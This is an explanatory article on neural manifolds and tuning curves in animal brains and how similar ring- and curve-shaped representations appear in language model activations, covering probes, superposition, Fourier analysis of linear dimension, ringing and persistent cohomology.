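# Neural manifolds and tuning curves in brains as a guide to reading artificial neural networks

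## Tuning curves, population activity and network activations

Many neurons fire most at one particular value of some quantity, such as the direction an animal faces or its location, and fire less as the quantity moves away from that value. A neuron's tuning curve is its average response as a function of the quantity. If the response of each neuron in a population is treated as one coordinate of a point, the point moves along a curved shape as the quantity changes. Neuroscientists call this shape a neural manifold. It often has only one or two dimensions, although it lies in a space with one axis per neuron. Researchers have found comparable shapes in the internal activity of large language models, for quantities such as calendar time and geographic position, but neuroscientists began measuring such shapes much earlier.

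### Tuning curves of single cells

Head direction cells are a clean example. James Ranck reported them in rats in 1984, and Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, measured them in detail. Rats searched for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across. A camera tracked two small lights on the animal's head 60 times a second, while fine wires in its brain picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. After eight minutes the researchers sorted the samples into angular bins, as narrow as 6°, and computed a firing rate for each:

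$$f(\theta)=\frac{\text{spikes while the head pointed into bin }\theta}{\text{seconds the head spent in bin }\theta}$$

The division matters. Without it, a rat that happened to face north for half the session would make every cell look tuned to north.

Each curve was roughly triangular, with one peak at the cell's "preferred direction" and a straight decline on either side. Peak firing rates ranged from 5 to 115 spikes per second, with a mean of 35, and each cell fired little or not at all outside a range of about 90°. The preferred directions of 24 cells were spread evenly around the circle.

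A tuning curve averages over every variable except its own. A cell that followed location could therefore appear tuned to direction if the rat tended to face one way in one part of the cylinder. Taube and colleagues checked for this and found that location had very little effect. Only 61 of their 239 cells were head direction cells, and another 142 fitted no class. A recording from a brain area can therefore contain many cells whose tuning, if any, nobody has identified.

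Hubel and Wiesel discovered orientation tuning in the cells of primary visual cortex, which they described in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). According to *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, they projected bars at various angles onto a screen in front of the animal and compared the cells' responses. Most responded selectively to one orientation. Orientation is a circular variable like head direction, but it repeats after 180°, because a bar looks the same after half a turn.

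Place cells fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. The first evidence for them was rather thin. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 units in 23 rats and based their case on 8 of them. These 8 fired only or mostly when the rat was on a particular part of a small platform and facing a particular way, and the clearest of them also required an experimenter's hand on the rat's back. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, discovered grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells share the spacing and orientation of the lattice but differ in its offset. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) credits John O'Keefe with the discovery of place cells and May-Britt and Edvard Moser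 with that of grid cells.

### From three neurons to a closed loop

The firing rate of a single head direction cell leaves the direction ambiguous, since a rate halfway up its triangular tuning curve occurs once on each side of the peak. A second cell with an overlapping curve can resolve the ambiguity, so the natural object of study is the population rather than the single cell.

*Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes the activity of $N$ neurons geometrically. The activity of each neuron in a short time window is one entry in a list, $y(t)=(y_1(t),\dots,y_N(t))$, called the population vector. This vector is also a point in a space with $N$ axes.

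Three neurons are enough to work through by hand. Let neurons A, B and C have preferred directions of 0°, 120° and 240°, and let each have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve with a peak of 35 spikes per second:

$$y_n(\theta)=35\,\exp\left(-\frac{d_n(\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_n(\theta)$ is the smaller angle between the head direction and the neuron's preferred direction, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. Real head direction cells have tuning curves too narrow for a demonstration with three neurons. With a range of 90° each, they would leave 30° gaps in which all three were silent and direction could not be read from the population vector. We therefore use $\sigma=72°$, a fifth of the circle, one of two widths that De and Chaudhuri use in their three-neuron illustration.

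| Head direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 35.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 60° | 24.7 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| 120° | 8.7 | 35.0 | 8.7 |
| 180° | 1.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| 240° | 8.7 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| 300° | 24.7 | 1.5 | 24.7 |
| 360° | 35.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Each row is a population vector. The last row repeats the first, so the point travels once round a closed loop as the head turns through a full circle. Each column is one neuron's tuning curve. The tuning curves and the loop are therefore two ways of reading the same table, and the curves of all the neurons together determine the loop's shape.

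Population activity can be written as $y(t)=F(x(t))+\xi(t)$, where $x$ is the latent variable behind the activity, $F$ converts it into $N$ firing rates, and $\xi$ is whatever remains, such as noise. The $n$-th component of $F$ is the tuning curve of neuron $n$. The latent variable can be internal. For head direction cells, it may be the brain's own estimate of heading, which can be wrong. If $F$ is smooth and maps different values of $x$ to different points, the noise-free points form a manifold, a shape that up close looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space.

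The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The loop has dimension one, because head direction alone is enough to locate a point, and this would still be true with a thousand neurons. For place cells in an animal moving on a flat floor, the dimension is two. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* that the joint activity of grid cells with a common spacing lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which also has dimension two.

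Linear dimension counts something else. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the space and orders them by the variance of the data along each. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction, the linear dimension at a threshold of 95% is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_L}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_N}\ge 0.95.$$

The loop in the table is almost flat. Two components capture more than 99.9% of its variance, so its linear dimension is two. Narrowing the curves to $\sigma=27°$, the other width in De and Chaudhuri's illustration, lowers the population vector at 60° to (3.0, 3.0, 0.0), and the loop dips towards the origin between each pair of peaks. Two components then capture only about 90% of the variance, so the linear dimension at 95% rises to three. The variable has not changed, and the intrinsic dimension is still one. A reported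 linear dimension therefore means little without its threshold. It can also depend on whether the analyst subtracted the mean activity first, as was done for the figures here and as most software does by default. De and Chaudhuri mostly leave the mean in, and they show that subtracting it reduces their lower bounds on linear dimension by at most one.

Vision researchers also use the word "manifold" for the cloud of population responses to one object category, such as every image of a dog in any pose, size or light. They usually ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the dog cloud from the cat cloud. Position within a cloud reflects variation that doesn't matter for identifying the category, whereas position on the head direction loop is what the population encodes. Results about separating category clouds therefore do not carry over to such loops without further argument.

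### Activations, probes and superposition

An artificial neural network computes in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Each number in such a list is the activation of one unit, and the whole list corresponds to the population vector.

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carry a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An experimenter can record every coordinate of the vector on as many inputs as they want, which no one can do with a brain.

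In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fed short strings, such as the name of a song with its performer, to the open-weight language model Llama 2-7b and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The strings named 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, so each recorded vector $x$ had a known release date $z$. Averaging the vectors for each year gives every coordinate of the residual stream a tuning curve for time.

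The standard tool for such pairs is the linear probe, a linear model that predicts the variable as $w^\top x+b$. The analyst fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on one part of the data and tests the prediction on the rest. A good score shows that a weighted sum of activations can recover the variable, but not that the network uses that sum.

Much of the appeal of probes comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Modell states it as the hypothesis that networks organise their representations so that linear projections can extract the features that matter for meaning. Early work focused on concepts that are either present or absent, and used a narrower form of the hypothesis in which each concept has a single direction that the network adds to the representation vector when the concept is present.

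A model presumably has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by storing concepts along directions that are not quite perpendicular and adding them together. Suppose three concepts have directions 120° apart in a plane, and only the first is present, at strength 1. A readout along the first direction gives 1, but a readout along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5 instead of the true value, 0. This error is called interference. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once.

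Modell writes the idea in a form that leaves room for more than single directions:

$$x=\phi_1(z_1)+\dots+\phi_m(z_m)+\eta(\xi)$$

The term $\phi_i(z_i)$ is the contribution of concept $i$ at its current value, and $\eta(\xi)$ covers everything else in the input. For a concept that is present or absent, $\phi_i$ switches one direction on or off. For a continuous concept such as time, $\phi_i$ may trace a curve through several dimensions, and that curve is the representation manifold. Modell's definition of superposition requires only that the contributions be summed, but in common use the word also implies that there are more concepts than dimensions.

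Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the sum. An SAE is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions $v_i$:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Training pushes most of the strengths $a_i$ to zero for any given input. The dictionary entries are the SAE's features, and a feature's strength can have a tuning curve just as a neuron's firing rate can. This design suits concepts that are each represented by a single direction. It fits a curved manifold less well, because no single direction spans the manifold and several features may each end up representing part of it.

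### Curved shapes and linear readout

Curved manifolds conflict only with the narrow form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has one direction. Modell argues that they are compatible with the broader hypothesis and with superposition, and that a manifold's shape determines which facts about the concept a linear projection can recover.

If a model stored years along a straight line, every linear readout of the year would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. A threshold on such a readout could pick out works released after 1980, but not works from the 1980s alone, because the 1990s lie further along the line in the same direction. If the line bends through more dimensions, some linear readouts can peak in the middle. The three-neuron loop is an example, because projecting it onto neuron A's axis is a linear readout and gives A's tuning curve, which peaks at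 0°. Modell found something similar in Llama 2-7b, where linear readouts at layer 16 approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. In a second dataset, of 17,381 places in the United States, they approximately separated many of the states.

If a network encodes direction as a closed loop, a linear probe for the raw angle will do badly even when the encoding is accurate. Any linear readout of the loop must return to its starting value after a full turn, whereas the angle climbs from 0° to 360° and then jumps back. On a circular loop, linear probes for the sine and cosine of the angle succeed.

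Finding the same manifold shape in a brain and an artificial network is weaker evidence than it seems that both represent a continuous variable in the same way. Modell notes that, under mild conditions, any continuous code that keeps different values apart will produce a manifold with the same topology as the variable, meaning the properties that survive stretching and bending without tearing. A circular variable therefore gives a loop in a rat, in a language model and in the table above, whatever the mechanism. A claim of closer similarity has to rest on properties that topology does not determine, such as the widths and spacing of the tuning curves, the linear dimension of the manifold, the connections that keep activity on it, and how behaviour changes when an experimenter moves the activity to a different point.

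## Why overlapping tuning curves form a curved manifold

Three neurons never need more than three principal components, so the loop of three idealised head direction neurons understates how high the linear dimension can be. De and Chaudhuri studied many neurons whose identically shaped Gaussian tuning curves cover a circle, and found that the tuning width determines the linear dimension. Their derivation also explains the ripples that appear when a loop has to fit into few dimensions.

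### From tuning width to linear dimension

Measure position on the circle as a fraction of a full turn, so that $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and give $N$ neurons the evenly spaced preferred values $\alpha_n=n/N$. Neuron $n$ responds with

$$y_n(x)=K\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\alpha_n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x-\alpha_n$ is the distance the short way round. The width $\sigma$ is also a fraction of the circle, so 27° becomes 0.075.

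Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix. With the mean activity left in, the entry $C_{mn}$ is the average of $y_m(x)\,y_n(x)$ over all $x$. The product of two Gaussians of equal width is a Gaussian centred midway between them, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the distance $\delta$ between their centres. Averaging over $x$ leaves only that factor:

$$C_{mn}=c(\delta)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

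The function $c$ is the covariance profile. Since it depends on distance alone, each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. To see why, take a wave that completes $p$ cycles round the ring of neurons, $v_n=e^{2\pi i pn/N}$, and multiply it by row $m$ of the matrix. Substituting $l=m-n$ gives

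$$\sum_n c\!\left(\tfrac{m-n}{N}\right)e^{2\pi i pn/N}=e^{2\pi i pm/N}\sum_{l}c\!\left(\tfrac{l}{N}\right)e^{-2\pi i pl/N}.$$

The right-hand side is the same wave times a number that does not depend on $m$. That number is the eigenvalue $\lambda_p$, and it is the Fourier transform of the covariance profile. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, so for large $N$

$$\lambda_p\propto\exp(-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2),\qquad p=0,\pm1,\pm2,\dots$$

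The wave with $p=0$ is constant and carries the mean activity. Each later pair, $p$ and $-p$, shares one eigenvalue and amounts to a cosine and a sine. In these coordinates the manifold is

$$F(x)\propto\left(\sqrt{\lambda_0},\ \sqrt{2\lambda_1}\cos2\pi x,\ \sqrt{2\lambda_1}\sin2\pi x,\ \sqrt{2\lambda_2}\cos4\pi x,\ \sqrt{2\lambda_2}\sin4\pi x,\ \dots\right).$$

If only the $p=1$ pair varied, the manifold would be a flat circle. The $p=2$ pair adds a smaller circle in a new plane, which the point goes around twice for each turn of the head. The $p=3$ pair adds another circle, which the point goes around three times, and so on. These faster motions bend the loop out of the plane of the first circle.

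At $\sigma=0.075$ the eigenvalues fall as follows.

| Cycles $p$ | Eigenvalue relative to $\lambda_0$ | Components so far | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.801 | 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.411 | 5 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.136 | 7 | 98% |

Six components hold 94.6%, just short of the usual 95% threshold, so this one-dimensional variable has a linear dimension of seven. Software that subtracts the mean removes the $p=0$ component and gives a dimension of six.

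Treating the sum of eigenvalues as the area under a smooth Gaussian gives a general formula. In $p$, that Gaussian has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma)$, and 95% of its area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The width of this interval is the approximate linear dimension:

$$L_{0.95}\approx\frac{1.96}{\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma}\approx\frac{0.44}{\sigma}$$

At $\sigma=0.075$ the formula gives 5.9, about one below the exact count, because it uses a smooth area to approximate a whole number of waves. De and Chaudhuri also subtract one from every computed dimension before plotting it, which matters when comparing a simulation with their plots.

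Narrower tuning curves give the manifold a higher linear dimension because a narrow bump requires many high-frequency waves. When the curves no longer overlap, each neuron fires only while all the others are silent. The covariance matrix then has equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance is 95% of the number of neurons. Overlap makes neighbouring neurons partly redundant, and when the overlap is broad, the manifold is a loop that lies nearly in a plane.

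Little of this depends on the Gaussian shape. By the uncertainty principles of Fourier analysis, a function concentrated on a small region has a spread-out Fourier transform, and Gaussians are the limiting case for several of these principles. De and Chaudhuri use one that holds for any profile. If only $K$ entries in a row of the covariance matrix are non-zero, at least $N/K$ eigenvalues are non-zero. The tuning curves can also have more than one peak. The Fourier transform still approximates the eigenvalues when neurons are unevenly spaced, or when the variable does not wrap around, as with elapsed time. In their simulations, adding neurons around favoured values, as hippocampal place cells cluster around rewards, left the linear dimension unchanged or raised it.

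Head direction cells have fairly broad tuning, so linear dimension may not overstate their intrinsic dimension by much. The overestimate should be much larger for rodent place cells, which can each cover less than 1% of a large environment.

### Several variables at once

With $D$ variables, each on its own circle, $p$ becomes a list of $D$ whole numbers, and

$$\lambda_p\propto\exp\left(-4\pi^2\sigma^2(p_1^2+\dots+p_D^2)\right).$$

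Every point of a $D$-dimensional grid now contributes one component. Eigenvalues shrink with distance from the origin, but the number of grid points at a given distance grows, and grows very fast when $D$ is large. Most of the variance therefore lies in a shell whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt D/\sigma$, and capturing it requires all the components from grid points within that radius. At $\sigma=0.075$, the 95% linear dimension is 7 for one variable, 43 for two and about 300 for three. For broad tuning to eight variables, De and Chaudhuri report more than 600,000 components. The formula gives about that number for $\sigma=0.1$.

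No recording could show 600,000 components, because the linear dimension cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons. De and Chaudhuri did not simulate that many neurons; they calculated the high-dimensional values from products of one-dimensional eigenvalues. The figure applies to the code in the limit of infinitely many neurons and infinite data. The dimension of recorded cortical activity is a separate empirical question. Noise does not weaken the theoretical result, because it can only add dimensions.

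The growth does not require bump-shaped tuning. Many models multiply one response by another, for example when attention scales a neuron's response to a stimulus:

$$y_n(x)=f_1(x_1,\alpha_{n1})\,f_2(x_2,\alpha_{n2})\cdots f_D(x_D,\alpha_{nD})$$

If the population includes every combination of the parameters $\alpha$, and the variables vary independently, each eigenvalue of the full covariance matrix is a product of one eigenvalue from each variable. We can scale the eigenvalues for one variable to add up to 1, treat them as probabilities and compute their Shannon entropy $H$ in bits. The linear dimension then grows roughly as $2^{DH}$. For the Gaussian example $H$ is about 2.6, so each further variable multiplies the dimension by about six. De and Chaudhuri found the same exponential growth with S-shaped tuning curves, which rise or fall across the range and have no preferred value in the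 middle, so the growth doesn't depend on sparse firing. It does depend on the population covering the combinations, and a brain area that responds to only a few of them could have a much lower linear dimension.

### Ringing

The same example, run backwards, shows what happens when a loop has fewer dimensions than it needs. Keep the top five components at $\sigma=0.075$ and discard the rest. The similarity between the population vectors for two directions, separated by $\delta$ of a turn, is then proportional to

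$$1+2(0.801)\cos2\pi\delta+2(0.411)\cos4\pi\delta.$$

The full code has the Gaussian covariance profile as its similarity. Scaled to 1 at zero separation, the two compare as follows.

| Separation | Full code | Top five components |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 60° | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 90° | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 120° | 0.007 | −0.06 |
| 150° | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| 180° | 0.00003 | 0.06 |

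The full similarity is positive everywhere and decreases steadily with separation. The truncated similarity is wider near zero, turns negative between about 97° and 148°, and then rises again. This rebound is called ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation that follows a sharp peak. It occurs because truncation removes the fast waves that cancelled the slow ones at large separations.

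An analyst can accidentally produce ringing by projecting data onto a few principal components before computing similarities. Computing the similarities in the full space as well can reveal this. Negative similarities alone are not evidence of ringing, because subtracting the mean activity makes the similarities between distant directions negative even in the full code. Ringing appears as a rise in similarity after the dip, whereas similarity in the full code keeps falling all the way to 180°, even after the mean is subtracted.

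Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used two toy models to explain ringing they had observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The first is close to the calculation above. They represented points around a circle by unit vectors in 150 dimensions, with each vector similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all those further away. Projecting the vectors onto the top five eigenvectors of their similarity matrix produced ringing, and the circle rippled when plotted in three dimensions. These eigenvectors give the best possible five-dimensional approximation to the desired similarities, so the ripples result from compression that is optimal by that criterion.

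In the other model, which involves no projection, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space and let them move. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in the circular order and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled closed curve, and their similarity matrix showed two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction made the curve bend more, as did adding dimensions. In three dimensions the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, which Gurnee and colleagues matched to published plots of how language models represent hues, dates and years. The simulation can get stuck in a bad arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where the curve tends to cross itself.

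Ringing is thus a form of the interference that superposition produces. The toy models show that compression is enough to cause ringing, but not that a trained network's curve forms the same way.

### What geometry leaves undetermined

The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Wei argued in 2021 that a population's tuning determines its geometry, but that the tuning can't be inferred from the geometry, because populations with different tuning can have the same geometry. By geometry they mean the arrangement of the population vectors relative to one another, which the distances between them capture.

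For example, the Fourier coordinates could be the responses of a second population in which no neuron has a bump-shaped tuning curve. One unit's response varies as $\cos2\pi x$, another's as $\sin2\pi x$, and others go through two or three cycles per turn, each with the amplitude given in the formula for $F(x)$ above. A constant baseline keeps the firing rates positive and leaves all distances unchanged. This population traces the same loop as the Gaussian one, rotated in the space of activities, and six such units reproduce nearly all of its shape. The manifold alone is not enough to tell which population produced it. Finding a ring in a network's activations therefore does not show that any unit prefers a particular value, and a search for bump-shaped tuning can fail even when the ring is there.

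Distance between population vectors also matters only in relation to noise. Fisher information makes this precise for nearby values. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* derives it by comparing the distributions of spike counts that two slightly different stimuli produce. Twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is approximately

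$$ds^2=dx^\top I(x)\,dx,$$

where $dx$ is the small change in the stimulus and $I(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix. The quantity $ds$ is a distance in units of discriminability: where it is large, an ideal observer of the neurons can tell the two stimuli apart easily.

For one variable, and independent Gaussian noise with the same variance $s^2$ in every neuron, the matrix reduces to a single number:

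$$I(x)=\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_n\left(\frac{dy_n}{dx}\right)^2$$

This is the squared speed of the point along the manifold, divided by the noise variance. For the ring of Gaussian tuning curves, the sum is proportional to $N/\sigma$. Narrowing the tuning from 72° to 27° multiplies both this sum and the linear dimension, given by the formula $0.44/\sigma$, by about 2.7. The loop becomes longer and more sharply bent, and neighbouring directions are better separated.

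With this kind of noise, rotating the loop in activity space doesn't change how much information the population carries, which depends only on the loop's geometry. If noise grows with firing rate, as it often does for spikes, two populations with the same distances can differ in Fisher information. Fisher information is also strictly local, so it doesn't show whether parts of the loop that represent very different directions pass close to each other, where a little noise could cause one direction to be mistaken for the other.

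### Circles from the statistics of text

Language models represent the twelve months roughly as a circle, although nobody built tuning curves into them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the circle to how often the names of the months appear near each other in text, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

They prove their results for word embedding models, which assign each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur close together. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur within a few words of each other, the relevant matrix is

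$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry of $M$ is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. Training makes the inner products of the word vectors approximate the entries of $M$, so the vectors encode the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, the twelve-by-twelve block for the months is circulant. Its eigenvectors are again waves, and the months lie on a circle with smaller, higher-frequency circles added.

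Up to this point the mathematics is the same as for head direction cells. The rows of De and Chaudhuri's matrix stand for neurons and those of Karkada and colleagues' matrix stand for values of the variable, but this makes no difference to the spectrum: a table of activities yields the same non-zero eigenvalues whether one compares its rows or its columns. The profile is different, however. In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between months. The eigenvalues are then proportional to

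$$\frac{1}{1+\pi^2\ell^2n^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of cycles per year and $\ell$ is the decay length of the exponential in half-years. They decline much more gradually than a Gaussian does, which leaves more of the fast ripples in place.

De and Chaudhuri assume tuning curves and derive a shape from them, but don't explain where the curves come from. Karkada and colleagues derive the shape from the text. Their theory predicts that the months form a circle, but it doesn't determine how individual coordinates are tuned, because rotating all the word vectors together doesn't change any inner product. It therefore gives no reason to expect a unit that prefers April.

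The predicted shapes matched those found in word vectors trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight language model from Google. For calendar years, which do not repeat in a cycle, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. The measured curve matched this prediction except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others.

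Karkada and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrence statistics between months by setting every entry of $M$ between two months to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 25,000 words in the vocabulary, still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The circle survives because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The circle thus reflects a hidden variable, the time of year, that influences a large part of the vocabulary.

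The proof does not extend to transformers, which adjust each word's vector to its context. In its simplest form, it also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative in the Wikipedia data. Karkada and colleagues derive the same shapes from a weaker assumption, but their fitted curves predict only the frequencies and relative sizes of the components well, and usually not their overall size.

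A separate group, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), repeated the analysis of calendar months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry in the month block with the average for month pairs at the same separation explained 87% of the block's variance, so the symmetry holds only approximately. The first four components still matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The paper also extends the theory from shifts along a circle to other symmetries. The extended theory correctly predicted two interleaved circles for major and minor chords in Bach's chorales.

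A circle can also arise when a network learns to reconstruct its input. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When the network compressed these lists to 1,000 dimensions, its directions for the months formed a circle. The months also formed a circle in a principal component analysis of the raw data. Overlap between directions can help the network when words are correlated, although it is usually seen as harmful in superposition. For example, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps the network rebuild "Christmas" when both are present.

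When Prieto and colleagues increased the compressed size, the circle of months disappeared and the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. In the word embedding theory, extra dimensions only add ripples and the circle remains. The two results are compatible because the training goals differ. An embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics however many dimensions it has, whereas an autoencoder can rebuild its input perfectly once every word has its own direction. A transformer does neither task, so neither result shows how its representations of months should change as it grows.

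Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that correlations in the input could not have produced. They trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and used each pair of numbers only once. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it could compute the sums with their sines and cosines. Accuracy stayed at 94% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded those values and replaced the rest with averages, but fell to 3% when they removed those directions instead. They propose checking whether any given circle follows the co-occurrence patterns in the data. This test may not show whether a large language model's circle of months comes from the text or from computation, since the text has the cyclic pattern and the model may also have learned to calculate with dates.

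## Recovering a ring or a torus from recorded neurons

An experimenter has no tuning curves to start from, only lists of spike times, and doesn't know whether the population vectors will form a ring, a torus or a shapeless cloud. The usual procedure for finding out has eight steps:

1. Convert each neuron's spikes into a firing rate that varies over time.
2. Select the cells to analyse together.
3. Reduce noise with principal component analysis.
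4. Thin the cloud of population vectors to a size that a computer can handle.
5. Count the holes in the cloud with persistent cohomology.
6. Repeat the analysis on shuffled data to see how prominent a hole can be by chance.
7. Use the holes to give every point coordinates, such as an angle on a ring.
8. Plot each cell's firing rate against those coordinates.

Ideally the animal's behaviour comes in only afterwards, as a check.

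### From spikes to a cloud of points

Most neurons fire no spikes in a ten-millisecond window, so a raw population vector consists mostly of zeros. Analysts therefore replace each spike with a Gaussian bump in time and add up the bumps. Noise scatters the points if the bumps are too narrow, but bumps that are too wide average over several positions on the manifold and can put points inside the hole that the analysis is meant to find. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, looked for the head direction ring in mice using bumps with a standard deviation of one second. A head turning at 90° per second covers a quarter of the circle in that time, so after finding the ring they reran the analysis with 250 milliseconds. Gardner and colleagues used 50 milliseconds for grid cells in rats and excluded moments when a waking rat moved slower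 than 2.5 cm per second.

The manifold that can appear depends on which cells are analyzed. Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 neurons from three rats, of which only a minority were grid cells. To find these, they compared each cell's map of firing across the floor with shifted copies of itself, then grouped the cells whose maps repeated with the same spacing and orientation. Each such group is a grid module. They found six modules and removed the cells that were also tuned to head direction, which left 65 to 149 cells per module.

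That selection relies on the rat's tracked position. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn, 2024) avoided this by grouping cells according to how their firing rates correlate at various time lags. Rybakken and colleagues first analysed all the cells, then repeated the analysis with only those whose firing carried enough information about the recovered angle. The second ring is cleaner, but it isn't independent evidence because the selection favours cells that fit the first ring.

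The next step is principal component analysis. Gardner and colleagues kept six components, and extending the Fourier argument from head direction cells to grid cells suggests why six is a natural choice. A grid cell's firing pattern repeats along three axes 60° apart. The slowest waves that fit such a lattice are a cosine and a sine along each axis, which makes six components. In the recordings, the rat's position explained the components after the sixth much less well, and the torus stood out most clearly when the analysis used six. Using the torus's clarity to justify six is slightly circular, since a torus was the expected result.

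Keeping too few components can create false holes. A bent ring may cross itself when projected onto a plane, which turns one loop into two. Rybakken and colleagues warn of this and assume that six dimensions are enough to prevent it.

Thinning is necessary because the computation uses groups of points as well as single points, and just 1,200 points can form 287 million triangles and 86 billion tetrahedra. One method keeps only points that lie at least a set distance apart, which preserves the extent of the cloud but also keeps outliers. Another favours points with many close neighbours, which removes outliers but may also remove points from states that the animal rarely visited. Hermansen and colleagues apply the first method, then the second.

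The main settings of the three analyses differ considerably.

| Setting | Rybakken and colleagues, head direction | Gardner and colleagues, grid cells awake | Hermansen and colleagues, grid cells of rat R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of smoothing | 1,000 ms, then 250 ms | 50 ms | 60 ms |
| Time between samples | 25.6 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| Principal components | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Points after thinning | 100 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
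| Shuffles for the barcode | none | 1,000 | 100 |

### Reading a barcode

Persistent cohomology works from the distances between points. It joins every two points that are no further apart than a chosen distance $r$, then fills in each triangle whose three sides are present and each tetrahedron whose six edges are present. The resulting shape has some number of separate pieces and holes. As $r$ grows from zero, pieces merge, and holes open and fill in. The method draws each hole as a bar from the value of $r$ at which it appears to the value at which it disappears. The full set of bars is called the barcode.

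Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are separate pieces while $r$ is below 0.52. At 0.52 each point joins its two neighbours, and the closed chain surrounds a hole. The hole lasts until $r=1.73$, when points a third of the circle apart join and their triangles cover the centre, so its bar runs from 0.52 to 1.73. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.1 also surround a hole, but that hole lasts only from 0.10 to 0.14, when opposite corners join. Analysts treat long bars as features of the underlying shape and short ones as products of noise.

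Noise can also shorten a genuine bar. A single outlier at the centre of the twelve points joins all of them at $r=1$, which closes the hole.

Holes come in several dimensions, and the number in each helps to identify the shape.

| Shape | Separate pieces (H⁰) | Loops (H¹) | Cavities (H²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure eight | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
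| 3-torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One of a torus's two loops runs the long way around the doughnut, and the other runs around its tube. The cavity is the space inside the tube. A 3-torus has three independent circular coordinates instead of a torus's two.

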